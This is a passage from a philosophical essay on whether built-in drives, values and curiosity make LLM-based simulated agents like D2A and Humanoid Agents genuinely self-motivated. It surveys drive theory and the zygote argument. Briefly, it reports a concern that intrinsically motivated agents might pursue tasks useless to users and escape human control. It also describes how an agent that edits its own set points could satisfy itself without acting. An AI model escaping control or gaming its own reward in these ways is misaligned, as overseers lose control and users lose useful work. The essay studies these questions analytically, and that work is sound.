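The result also depends on the dissatisfaction score, which rewards an agent for attending to whichever desire is least satisfied at the moment. A person who finishes a chapter before lunch, or keeps a dentist's appointment while hungry, would score worse than one who stopped to eat, but few people would say that the one who stopped had more initiative. The ablation shows that a plan made D2A less responsive to its desires, as one would expect.

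### The instruction to satisfy desires

D2A's prompts also tell the model to satisfy Alice's desires. Wang and colleagues describe her primary goal as living comfortably and fulfilling those desires with the things in the house. This is in tension with their criticism of agents that need explicit tasks, because the model is following a general instruction all day, even if nobody asks Alice for eggs at 8 am.

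ReAct had a similar instruction to satisfy its needs, but no information about their levels. The comparison is therefore between two agents told to satisfy their needs, only one of which can see the levels, rather than between an agent with its own desires and an agent with somebody else's task.

Deleting the request to act on Alice's feelings, while keeping the sentences that describe them, would help separate the effect of the desires from that of the instruction. If she still made breakfast when the prompt described her as hungry, the description alone would be enough. If she did unrelated things around the house instead, much of what looks like desire would come from the instruction. The first outcome seems more likely, since Eddy Lin had his snack in Smallville without even a hunger score, but Wang and colleagues didn't include this test in their ablations.

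### Values in place of needs

By 2026, some designers wanted drives less like hunger. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent with only bodily needs reacts to whichever need has run low and has no basis for choosing between, say, achievement and pleasure. Their household agent, ValuePlanner, uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which describes ten broad human motivations and how they support or conflict with each other.

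Zhang and colleagues reduced the ten values to seven for a character who lives alone. They dropped power, tradition and universalism because there is no society in the house. They split security into two values, one for the body and one for the surroundings, and merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship, which covers looking after things and keeping the place in order. They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement, and added enrichment, the enjoyment of doing everyday things properly, such as tidying a room before relaxing in it.

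ValuePlanner includes part of Schwartz's self-direction value under enrichment. It leaves out the rest, which concerns choosing one's own actions, on the grounds that any autonomous agent "embodies this by construction". That reasoning assumes that such an agent directs itself, which is the question at issue. As in D2A, a loop keeps calling the model and the prompt sets its goal, which in ValuePlanner is the largest possible gain in value.

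Each character has a fixed weight for each value. An activity's worth to a character is the sum of its gains on each value, each multiplied by that value's weight. Suppose that cleaning the kitchen adds 4 to stewardship and playing a game adds 4 to hedonism. For a character who weights stewardship at 0.8 and hedonism at 0.2, cleaning is worth 3.2 and the game 0.8. For a character with the opposite weights, cleaning is worth 0.8 and the game 3.2. The model proposes a series of goals, then criticizes and improves them in response to a second prompt. A conventional planning program works out the individual movements.

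The weights never change, so they act more like the fixed emotions in Humanoid Agents and don't count as drive variables. The character's energy and fullness do change and can affect the order of activities. In one example, an exhausted character who valued achievement slept before turning to other goals. But a weight for stewardship doesn't fall after an hour of cleaning as hunger does after a meal. To discourage the agent from repeatedly wiping the same table, Zhang and colleagues had to specify that an activity brings less value each time the agent repeats it.

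ValuePlanner scored 17.08 and D2A scored 11.91 in the same comparison. All the designs were given the character's values, so having them can't explain the difference. Without the rounds of criticism, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, close to the other designs. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from checking the plan several times before starting.

### Needs for a conversation

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes needs that suit a chatbot better than hunger would, including competence, reducing uncertainty, staying connected to the user, caring for the user and keeping within legitimate bounds. The agent would try to keep each need within a target range rather than maximize it, since users would soon find an agent that maximized caring unbearable.

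In their formula, the urge to act on a need is u = ω × φ(t − n), where t is the target level, n is the current level, ω is the need's importance, and φ is a function that can make the urge rise sharply as the gap widens. The urge is based on the same gap as D2A's dissatisfaction, but the formula can give more weight to some needs than others, and to one large gap than to several small ones. The urges would help set the agent's manner, such as how cautious or quick it is. A scoring formula would choose a type of action, with staying silent as one option, before the model wrote any words.

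Their cycle starts by reading the user's latest turn, so in an ordinary exchange the user would usually determine when such an agent acted, even though it would have a rich set of needs. Alice acts at every step with nobody talking to her because of the loop, not because her desires are better.

Mikeda and Goertzel criticize D2A because its desires are "text-prompted" and not grounded in lasting need deficits. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with how D2A works, since its desire scores persist from one step to the next, decay over time and change after each activity. After Alice eats breakfast, the sentence describing her hunger changes because the stored score has changed. If the desires were only text in a prompt, that sentence would still describe her as hungry.

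The scores affect Alice's choices only through sentences that the model reads and can ignore. The model also determines how much each activity changes the scores, so the stored numbers partly reflect its own judgments. Mikeda and Goertzel want "explicit persistent variables that causally constrain action selection" and that the agent updates by learning from outcomes. D2A has persistent variables, and the slower improvement without the verbal descriptions is evidence that they influence what Alice does, though "constrain" is too strong. But D2A doesn't learn from outcomes. A bad breakfast changes Alice's scores but not the method she uses to choose the next one.

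Mikeda and Goertzel's own design would use the variables more directly, in the formula that scores each type of action. A language model would still help suggest the actions and would write the replies. They describe the proposal as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system, so it has no results to compare with D2A's.

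## The view that built-in drives make an agent self-motivated

An agent that cooks eggs because its hunger score is high, as Alice might in D2A, seems to have set the task itself, whereas one that cooks them because a user asked is carrying out the user's task. Some researchers hold that this difference is real and that built-in drives make an agent's activity its own. They worked out this view decades before language models, mostly with robots and animals in mind.

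### Goals that come from motivations

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, the computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define an autonomous agent as an agent with motivations. They define "agent" unusually broadly, as an object that serves a goal, even if it has no goal of its own. A coffee cup on an empty table is only an object, but when somebody fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee.

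The cup's goal comes from the coffee drinker. If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno argue that to do this, an agent needs something more basic than goals, which they call motivations. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as having robbed a bank. A motivation such as greed doesn't describe any particular state of affairs, but it can give somebody a reason to rob a bank.

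Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot whose motivations are achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Its normal goal is to fit tires to cars. If its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging its batteries, and if it has worked so long that it might overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because its goals "are not imposed". They treat the robot as the source of its goals, though a critic would trace them back to the engineer who chose its motivations.

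The 1995 paper did not explain how a motivation produces a goal. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) explains this by giving each motivation a strength and each agent a store of known goals. Hunger, for example, grows while the agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats. The agent compares the goals in its store and adopts the set that would most relieve its motivations, taking into account the goals it already has.

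The character who left her desk for an apple at 3 pm fits this account well. Her low fullness is the motivation and getting an apple is the goal. In one respect she fits it better than the robots do, because the 1998 design can adopt only goals already in its store, while a language model doesn't need its goals listed in advance.

The definition also covers characters without any drive variables. A motivation can be any desire or preference that leads to goals, and the 1998 version allows its strength to be fixed. John Lin's love of helping people, which is just a phrase in his description, would therefore count, and so would ValuePlanner's unchanging weights. Anyone who accepts this definition should probably call the Smallville characters autonomous too. But fixed traits alone can't explain why an agent responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, because, as Luck and d'Inverno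 point out, something inside it must have changed.

### What a desire does

McFarland and Bosser analyzed animals, humans and robots alike as control systems with several tasks to manage. They held that intelligent behavior should be defined by its outcome, whatever mechanism produces it. Their view gives one reason to call fullness a motivation even though it is a number in a file.

Functionalism, a related position in the philosophy of mind, defines mental states by their causes and effects, so the same state could occur in a brain or a computer. *Against Coercion* defends functionalism and concludes that an AI system with internal states "functionally identical" to human desires has desires.

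A person's desire for food usually arises when she has gone without it. It inclines her to do whatever she believes will get her some, and it fades after she eats. Low fullness in Humanoid Agents follows a similar pattern. It results from hours without a meal, is designed to make eating more likely, and is no longer mentioned in the prompts once the character has eaten enough. If that pattern is all there is to wanting food, the character wants food.

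Any desire must belong to the agent as a whole, because the score has no effect outside a prompt and the language model keeps nothing between calls. *Against Coercion* supports its case with research on concepts inside language models, but that research can't show that a score kept outside the model is a desire.

The argument is weakest on how much of the pattern has to match. Human hunger also makes food harder to ignore and work harder to concentrate on, and it sours people's moods. In Humanoid Agents, hunger mainly raises a question about the day's plan. *Against Coercion* grants that the emotional tone of human thought, and what humans find salient, probably depend on human physiology, but calls it "pure speciesism" to require such features of all thinking. That reply is fair for emotional tone but less convincing for salience, because part of what a desire does is influence what an agent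 notices. D2A comes closer than Humanoid Agents on salience, because Alice's hunger is in the prompt at every step and competes with ten other desires. It seems reasonable to call her hunger "a simple desire", as long as readers don't assume it has the other features of human hunger.

Philosophers who reject functionalism object that no account of causes and effects captures what hunger feels like. Someone who thinks drives make an agent self-motivated may not need to settle this. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that an agent can be autonomous without being a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly for it. If so, Alice's hunger could explain why she eats breakfast, and even make eating it her own idea, even if missing breakfast would not be bad for her.

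### One need, many actions

A need also differs from a typical task in that it doesn't specify an action. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a small humanoid robot two needs, energy and hydration, and put it in an arena with red balls for food and green balls for drink. When the robot is hungry and no red ball is in view, it wanders and moves its head from side to side. When its camera detects a red ball, it turns its head to center the ball and walks toward it. Once close enough, it reaches out and "eats". The same hunger can lead to any of these actions, depending on the surroundings.

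The surroundings also affect which need the robot attends to. Lewis and Cañamero calculate the strength of each motivation as

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

where the deficit is the distance from the ideal level, the cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball, and α sets how much the sight of a ball counts. Suppose the robot has an energy deficit of 40 and a hydration deficit of 50. With no balls in view, thirst is stronger, at 50 to 40. If a red ball comes into view and α × cue is 0.5, hunger rises to 40 + 20 = 60, and the robot goes for the food although it is thirstier.

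This is more flexible than an order to walk three meters and pick up a ball, but many tasks are flexible too. Somebody told to get dinner for the family will look in the fridge, go to the shop or phone for a pizza, depending on the circumstances. The variety of actions shows that a need leaves the choice of means open, but it doesn't by itself show that the need isn't an order. A better contrast is that a task like this ends when dinner is on the table, while a need comes back and its strength relative to other needs keeps changing. Even so, a standing order to keep a battery charged has much in common with a need for energy.

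A need also doesn't tell an agent what would satisfy it. Su (2026), in *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems*, describes agents that turn a change in their internal state into a question, such as whether to stop or repair something, and then into a task. Su compared three kinds of prompt in a simulation where several agents depended on food that could run out and grow back. Agents whose prompts covered only their own internal state missed meals more often than agents whose prompts also described the environment. Adding information about the other agents cut the remaining missed meals by more than 60% over twenty days. All of these agents had needs, and the large differences came from the other information in their prompts. Su also gave them an overall goal, "living better", so the questions didn't come from the needs alone.

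### Learning what satisfies a need

In both Humanoid Agents and D2A, the language model has already learned that food relieves hunger. The most developed version of the drive view explains how an agent could learn this from its own experience. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favor the actions that bring more reward. The designer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate the reward from the state of the agent's body.

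They define drive, D, as the distance between the body's current state and its set points:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the current level of one need, h* is its set point, the sum runs over all the needs, and m and n control how quickly the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

With a single need and m = n = 1, the drive equals the gap between the current level and the set point. Suppose an agent has a fullness of 4, a set point of 10, and soup that adds 5 points a bowl.

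| Step | Fullness before | Drive before | Fullness after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bowl | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Second bowl | 9 | 1 | 14 | 4 | −3 |

The second bowl of soup overshoots the set point, so it is punishing where the first was rewarding. The agent has no separate rule for stopping after one bowl.

The agent starts with no information about soup, so it expects a reward of 0. After each bowl, it moves its expectation part of the way, say 40%, toward the reward it received. The first bowl then raises the expectation from 0 to 2, and the next bowl at a fullness of 4 raises it by 40% of the remaining 3 points, to 3.2. The agent learns separately not to eat soup at a fullness of 9, because its expectations depend on its internal state as well as its surroundings.

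Other values of m and n make the drives behave more like an animal's. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the gap. An apple that adds one point is worth 36 − 25 = 11 to an agent six points short of food, but only 4 − 1 = 3 to one two points short. If the second agent is also three points short of water, the apple's value falls to about 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to animal experiments in which one need suppresses interest in another, and give the example that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. In D2A's dissatisfaction score, a larger gap doesn't make the same gain worth more, and one need doesn't reduce the value of meeting another.

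They also prove that an agent that maximizes its total reward keeps its needs as close as possible to their set points over time, provided that later rewards count for less. For example, an agent that is six points short of food can eat its fill now for a reward of 6, or it can wait one step, become seven points short, and then eat. Waiting brings rewards of −1 and then 7, which also add up to 6, so if both count in full, the agent has no reason to eat sooner. If a reward one step away counts for only 90% of its value, waiting is worth −1 + 6.3 = 5.3, and eating now is better.

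The proof supports the drive view because it shows that, for this agent, pursuing reward is equivalent to looking after itself. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* (2018) applies a similar idea to a robot that has to learn which actions keep its needs satisfied. The paper describes the robot as deciding what to do "without predefined goals", though its designers also gave it the objective of feeling good.

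### What learning adds to a described drive

A language model told that Alice is hungry can suggest breakfast on her first morning, but a learner with no experience has to try things at random. Keramati and Gutkin simulated such a learner with one need. It started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down in each trial. Moves toward the set point brought rewards, and moves away brought punishments. Over 1,500 trials, the average state of 100,000 simulated agents converged on the set point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it. The agents had to learn which direction was better, but the reward formula already favored moves toward the set point.

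Learning also lets an agent act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up at the cue. Simulated agents that could choose between warming up and doing nothing learned the same response.

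A hunger threshold can't make an agent eat in anticipation of later hunger. In Humanoid Agents, a character with a fullness of 4 and a long journey ahead gets no prompt about hunger. The language model may still send her to lunch early because its training data describes people eating before long journeys, but then the idea comes from the model, not from her hunger.

In another experiment, thirsty animals pecked at a key that delivered water, first more often and then less. Keramati and Gutkin's model explains the increase by the animals learning that the key works, and the decline by their thirst being satisfied. The simulated animals could also do nothing at any step, an option that D2A doesn't give Alice when it prompts for her next activity. A learned drive can therefore influence when an agent acts as well as which action it selects, even though a loop still presents the choice at every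 step.

A useful test would be a world where soup makes people hungrier. The learner would give up soup after enough bad meals, but a language model would probably keep proposing it, at least until the record of earlier meals in the prompt led it to stop. The learner's preferences come from what has happened to it, which is close to what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mean by authentic autonomy, while Alice's come largely from what people have written about breakfast. Judged by what selects the activity, the learner therefore has a better claim to be self-motivated than Alice does.

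The theory has been developed for bodily needs, however. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies it to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over long periods. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to rewards not tied to a regulated bodily quantity, such as company or novelty, remains a key challenge. A designer can invent a set point for social contact, as D2A does, but the theory gives no independent reason to think that the need for company is regulated like the need for food.

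### Is a thermostat self-motivated?

If responding to a shortfall until it is gone is enough for self-motivation, a thermostat seems to qualify, which makes the view too broad. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a 2021 review, itself uses a thermostat to introduce robots' needs, so the comparison isn't a hostile one.

Luck and d'Inverno could answer that a thermostat has a goal, a room at 20 degrees, but no motivation from which to generate new goals. This is difficult to defend because their formal definition requires only one motivation, and the 1998 design requires only one goal in its store. A thermostat could meet both conditions if keeping the room warm counts as its motivation and turning on the heater as its only known goal. They could reply that a thermostat doesn't desire anything, but they would then need an account of desire that excludes it. The simple functional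 account doesn't exclude it, since a cold reading arises from a lack of heat, leads to heating and disappears when the room is warm.

Luck and d'Inverno also treat autonomy as all-or-nothing, which makes the problem worse. If the thermostat counts as autonomous, it is as autonomous as the factory robot, or as the programmers they give as examples of autonomous agents.

Keramati and Gutkin have a better answer, because their learner would behave differently from a thermostat. They simulated an animal that presses a lever for one gram of food during the first hour and an eighth of a gram during the second. A thermostat-like animal presses whenever its level drops below the set point, so when the portions shrink, it switches from a slow, steady rate to a faster one. The learner still expects a full gram, so it waits as long as usual before pressing. The small portion leaves it well short of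 its set point, and it presses many times in quick succession before settling into a new rhythm. The simulation predicts this burst, and an experiment with real animals could test it.

This suggests treating self-motivation as a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing. A thermostat regulates one quantity with one response and has no memory of how well the response worked, so calling it self-motivated adds nothing to the explanation that it turns on at 18 degrees. Lewis and Cañamero's robot chooses what to do from two needs and what it can see, and Keramati and Gutkin's learner also changes its behavior based on the results.

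Humanoid Agents is harder to place on this scale because its hunger score is about as simple as a thermostat, but the language model produces the variety in how a hungry character behaves.

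## The view that built-in drives are still the designer's goals

In Humanoid Agents, boredom sets in faster than hunger because the researchers wanted the need for fun to have more effect. That gave them a reason to want a bored character, but it gives the character no reason to want anything, and the character can't change the rate. Critics of the drive view start from facts like this one. Their argument has three steps:

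1. The designer chooses which needs an agent has, the set points that count as satisfied and the decay rates.
2. The agent can't revise any of these.
3. So whatever the agent does to meet its needs serves the designer's purpose, even when nobody chose the particular act.

Critics can accept that low fullness sent the character to the kitchen at 3 pm and that the language model picked the apple. They dispute only whose purpose eating the apple serves. The conclusion that it serves the designer's purpose depends on an unstated premise, that a purpose belongs to whoever set the standard the agent is trying to meet. Critics defend that premise in quite different ways.

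*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two levels of autonomy. An agent with weak autonomy chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals that someone else defined. An agent with strong autonomy also sets its own goals and values, and can revise its behavior when necessary. The character with the apple has weak autonomy at most.

Defenders of built-in drives sometimes give critics their strongest argument. *Behavior believability in virtual worlds* calls an agent merely "automated" if its creator gave it its goals at design time, and recommends giving the agent needs and wants instead. But the creator also gives the agent its needs and wants at design time. Luck and d'Inverno could reply that a need, unlike a goal, leaves the agent to work out what to pursue. That is true, but it explains how the agent selects an activity, which the critics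 have already conceded.

### Built-in curiosity

Curiosity may be a better candidate than hunger for a drive that is the agent's own, because hunger comes with such a specific standard. Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when someone does something for its own sake, as when a child plays with a puppy. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) classes a robot's needs for energy and physical safety as extrinsic, and reserves "intrinsic" for needs that help it gain knowledge and skills. But a designer has to build in either kind, so the label describes what a need is for and doesn't settle whose it is.

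Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, gave a small rolling robot a drive of the intrinsic kind. The robot adjusts its behavior to increase predictive information, which is how much its past sensor readings reveal about its future ones:

predictive information = uncertainty about the future − uncertainty about the future given the past

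Suppose a sensor has four possible readings. If all four are equally likely, there are two bits of uncertainty about the next one. The robot's score is this uncertainty minus whatever remains once past readings are known. A robot stuck against a wall always gets the same reading, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. If the readings are random, past ones don't help predict the next, and the score is 2 − 2 = 0. The robot scores 2 − 0 = 2 only if its readings vary a lot and it can predict them from earlier ones. A robot driven to raise this score therefore tends to explore without being told where to go.

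The calculation doesn't depend on whether a sensor measures light or speed. A widely accepted definition of intrinsic motivation, which Scheunemann and colleagues quote, requires this, so it rules out any measure that assumes a reading stands for energy or temperature. By that definition, a hunger score isn't intrinsic motivation, no matter who installed it.

Even so, Scheunemann and colleagues say that such motivations "are thus actually extrinsic", because humans gave them to the robots. They connect true intrinsic motivation with self-making, or giving oneself one's own laws, and hold that any outside control during an agent's creation would undermine it. This standard is very strict, since parents and teachers control much of a child's development, and it would be odd to say that an adult who learned to love reading from her mother has never read a book for its own sake.

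Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) make a narrower objection in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They call built-in curiosity an "approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation" because it merely rewards an agent for things like covering unexplored ground. In theories of creativity, intrinsic motivation is an interest in the task itself, which can lead people to reframe a problem because they would enjoy it more that way. The objection concerns what the motive does, so a better design could in principle answer it. Franceschelli and Musolesi aren't sure anyone should want that, because an agent with authentic intrinsic motivation might prefer enjoyable tasks that are useless to its users, and might escape human control.

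They add that an agent built on a language model can choose its next action but can't refuse to produce a response. In D2A, for example, the program requires an activity from Alice at every step. But refusing to respond is different from refusing to act. If "do nothing" were among her options, Alice could decline breakfast, though the model would still have to output that choice.

### Goals that matter to the agent itself

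The philosopher Pim Haselager (2005) looked for common ground between roboticists, who call a robot autonomous if it copes without supervision, and philosophers who require an agent to act on goals it chose. Robots fail the philosophers' test because their goals come from programmers. But according to *Autonomy* (2007), a blog post about his argument, Haselager held that a system can own a goal it didn't choose if the goal matters to its own success or failure. This happens when the goal arises from the way the body and its control system continually keep the body's internal conditions stable. On this view, a robot that regulates its own energy is to some extent pursuing its own goal, even though it isn't free to ignore it.

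Haselager is therefore only partly a critic, since he allows that the first two steps of the argument can be true of a robot and the conclusion still false. This does little to help the case for the characters in Humanoid Agents, however, because they are not harmed when their fullness falls to 0.

Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that a robot needs more than a regulated battery to have goals of its own. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs labeled hunger and thirst. They accept that the inputs affect what the robot does, but consider it metaphorical at best, and possibly misleading, to say that it drinks because it wants to avoid being thirsty. In their view, only an observer gives the inputs that meaning, and adding a system of values to a robot just makes the route from its sensors to its motors more complicated. Functionalists would reply that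 a desire is a complicated route of the right kind.

Froese and Ziemke's own account draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that an organism has to keep going in order to exist, while a machine exists whether or not it is running. In a living cell, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting apart. If either fails, the cell ceases to exist. Froese and Ziemke use the term constitutive autonomy for systems like this, whose processes produce one another and thereby the system itself. They also require adaptivity, meaning that the system detects when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and acts to move away from them. Without adaptivity, a system could only survive or be destroyed, and no surviving state would be better or worse for it than another. On this view, a robot has nothing to be concerned about, because it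 is still the same robot when its battery is flat.

They give the example of a robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. If an experimenter added a rule that it must also stay on one side, crossing the middle would break the rule but make no difference to the robot itself. The hunger threshold in Humanoid Agents is open to the same objection. If the designers raised it from 3 to 5, every character with a fullness of 4 or 5 would count as hungry, even though its fullness had not changed.

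The most important gap in this account is that it doesn't explain why a cell should have a purpose just because it has to keep working to exist. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that this doesn't follow by logical necessity, and suggest judging the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. *Living systems*, a critique of this school of thought and especially its talk of purposes, argues that facts about how organisms and environments interact don't justify such talk. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, and nobody thinks it has a purpose. Froese and Ziemke can exclude the flame because it does nothing to get more wax when it runs low. But a robot can regulate its battery charge, so they still need to explain why the same kind of regulation gives a cell a purpose but not a robot.

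Hunger strikes are a problem for some versions of this view. *Interrogating artificial agency* summarizes a version in which a system's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. By that standard, a prisoner who refuses food for a political cause is pursuing a goal that isn't hers, even though it is probably more her own than most of her other goals. Froese and Ziemke can avoid this result because they require the agent to maintain itself but don't say that each of its goals must help it do so.

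### People did not choose hunger either

The obvious reply to the three-step argument is that it also applies to people. People don't choose to get hungry, and they can't decide to stop needing food. If unchosen drives make an agent's purposes someone else's, then a person who eats out of hunger is also serving someone else's purposes. To answer this reply, critics have to find a relevant difference between a person's hunger and a character's.

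One possible difference between the character and a person is that a designer intended the character to get hungry, whereas natural selection has no intentions, so a person's purposes can't belong to anyone else. But if dice rolls had set the threshold and decay rates in Humanoid Agents and produced the same values, nobody would have intended hunger to begin at 3. The character would still behave exactly as before, and it is hard to see how the dice could have made her hunger more her own. Sheepdogs also suggest that a designer's intention doesn't settle whose drive it is. Farmers bred them for the urge to herd and have a purpose in the herding, but the urge still belongs to the dog, which presumably has a purpose in it too.

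An experiment in artificial evolution also counts against giving origins so much weight. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compared two kinds of small neural network that evolved to control simulated organisms in the same environment. In one kind, signals ran only from input to output, while the other contained a group of elements that constrained one another. The two were equally fit, but Albantakis argues that only the second forms a causally autonomous entity, and that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what the system is rather than what it does. If that is right, a history of selection can't settle who owns a goal, because both networks had such a history.

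Froese and Ziemke also argue that artificial evolution is not enough, because an evolutionary program needs entities to evaluate and a designer has to specify them, at least roughly. They want designers to create conditions in which an agent could form itself. This still restricts what the designer may do, but their underlying test is about how the agent exists now, so a critic who adopts it has largely given up the argument from origins.

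Another candidate is that people can reflect on their drives and resist them. They diet and fast, and some decide that an appetite is bad for them and try to get rid of it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call the most advanced form of autonomy self-governance, which they think requires some form of consciousness. Self-governing agents control their behavior with rules they made themselves. A character in Humanoid Agents can resist hunger in a thin sense, since the program only prompts the model for whether to change the plan, and the output may be no. A designer could even store a resolution to fast among the character's memories. It is much harder to say whether that would be reflection or just a good imitation of how people write about fasting.

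The ability to reflect on a drive may not matter for the present question, because a newborn baby can't reflect on her hunger. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count cats as agents, while saying that it isn't up to a cat whether it eats catnip. If hunger can belong to a baby or a cat, then a drive can belong to an agent that can't question it. Reflection seems to matter more for whether an agent governs itself than for whether it has purposes of its own.

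The most convincing difference is that bodies depend on food. A baby who gets no milk dies, so feeding matters to her whatever anyone else intended. *Naturalizing relevance realization* treats this kind of dependence as the basis of acting on one's own behalf, because an organism has to drive the process that keeps it alive and dies when that process stops. A simulated character whose fullness reaches 0 has nothing comparable at stake.

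But dependence alone may not be enough for agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that single-celled organisms regulate themselves without being authentic, because their reactions to light depend on what kind of organism they are, not on what each has learned. A cell would therefore have its own purposes on Froese and Ziemke's account but would not have agency on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's.

A designer could also make an agent's existence depend on its energy, and some simulations do remove an agent that runs out. Froese and Ziemke would probably regard this rule as another constraint imposed from outside. They report that researchers in their field disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing.

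### A person designed to perform one act

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a human being designed to bring about a particular event. A goddess called Diana wants the event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws fix everything that will happen, and she knows enough about both to predict it. She assembles a zygote, a fertilized egg, inside a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later weighs his options, judges one act to be best and performs it, bringing about the event. Ernie is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control, and nobody coerces him.

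Mele used the case to state an argument against free will in a deterministic universe. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible. But in a deterministic universe there is no significant difference between how his zygote came about and how anyone else's did. So nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is free.

Diana controls Ernie far more precisely than any designer controls a character in Humanoid Agents. She chose the specific act he would perform, while the designers only set a hunger threshold and left the choice of an apple to the model. If her intention doesn't stop Ernie's act from being his own, the designers' intention alone shouldn't stop eating the snack from being the character's own act.

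Compatibilists, who believe that people can act freely even if determinism is true, have an answer to Mele's argument. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), starts with a couple who conceive Ernie despite using contraception. He then changes the story in steps, so that the couple first want a baby, then want one with certain traits, and finally intend their child to perform a particular act thirty years later. Fischer thinks none of these changes affects whether the adult Ernie is responsible for what he does.

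In another version, Mary spends the night at a fertility clinic, where a random-number generator determines whether a mindless robot implants a zygote in her or in another patient. Mary gets the zygote, and it grows up to be Ernie. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has detailed plans for Ernie, and keeps everything else the same. Again he can't see what difference this makes to Ernie's responsibility. In *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, Huoranszki similarly argues that having no control over one's zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

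Fischer claims only a stalemate. Readers who begin with Diana may conclude that ordinary people aren't free either, and those who begin with John and Mary may conclude that Ernie is as free as anyone. Some other compatibilists accept that Ernie isn't free and say that Diana's plan sets him apart from everyone else. If they are right, characters with designers are in Ernie's position, unlike ordinary people.

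The clinic example is persuasive on the narrow point that an intention formed thirty years earlier can't change what kind of decision Ernie makes. It helps the case for simulated agents less than it may seem to, because Ernie's responsibility, if he has it, comes from deliberating well and controlling himself. A character with a hunger score would have to qualify through her own abilities. The example also concerns moral responsibility, which the baby doesn't need for her hunger to be her own.

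Another difference favors the critics. Diana intervenes only once, but the designers of a simulated agent can keep intervening. In one of the Humanoid Agents experiments, they set Rachel's fullness to 0 before she woke up. Someone who could do that to Ernie every morning would have a better claim than Diana to be the source of what he does next. Critics might therefore do better to base their case on the designer's continuing control than on who chose the drives.

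### Agents that rewrite their own set points

The second step of the argument, that the agent can't revise its drives, suggests building agents that can. Some robots already do this in a limited way. *Allostatic control for robot behavior regulation* describes a system with several modules, each of which acts to keep something at a desired value, and a higher-level controller that changes those values to keep the whole system stable. The researchers estimated the model's parameters from the behavior of rats and then used it to control a simulated robot and a real one. A thermostat that lowered its own set point at night would be a simple equivalent. But somebody also designed the controller, so the critic can apply the first step of the argument to it.

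Giving the agent complete freedom creates a different problem. In the earlier example, after Alice ate alone, her only shortfall was in social contact, which was 4 points below its expected level. If she could edit that level, she could lower it by 4 and be satisfied without phoning anyone. An agent that cared only about reducing its dissatisfaction would lower every expected level to match its current state, and do so again whenever a need fell, so it would never have a reason to cook or go to bed.

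To rewrite her set points sensibly, Alice would need a standard for judging which ones are worth having. That standard could be another rule from the designer, or it could come from what the language model learned from human writing about how sociable a person ought to be. In either case, a critic can ask whose standard it is. If the set points were instead chosen at random, the choice would no longer reflect the designer's purpose, but it would not reflect a purpose of Alice's either.

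An Alice who edited her own set points might satisfy some critics but not others. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* counts a system's goals as intrinsic if the system itself regulates how they develop, so that commands, fixed rewards and designers' scripts don't fully determine them. Alice might well pass that test. She would fail the one that Scheunemann and colleagues describe, because humans would still have been involved in making her. For Froese and Ziemke, the editing would make no difference, since her existence still wouldn't depend on anything she did.

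People can't meet the demand that an agent choose all its standards, including the ones it uses to choose the others. Mickelson examines an explanation of Mele's case on which Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself, regardless of whether determinism is true. If that explanation is right, free will is impossible for everyone. A woman who trains herself to want less sugar may do it because she wants to stay healthy, and she didn't choose that desire from a position of having no desires. If her decision is still her own, critics can't reject Alice's revisions merely because they start from something Alice was given.

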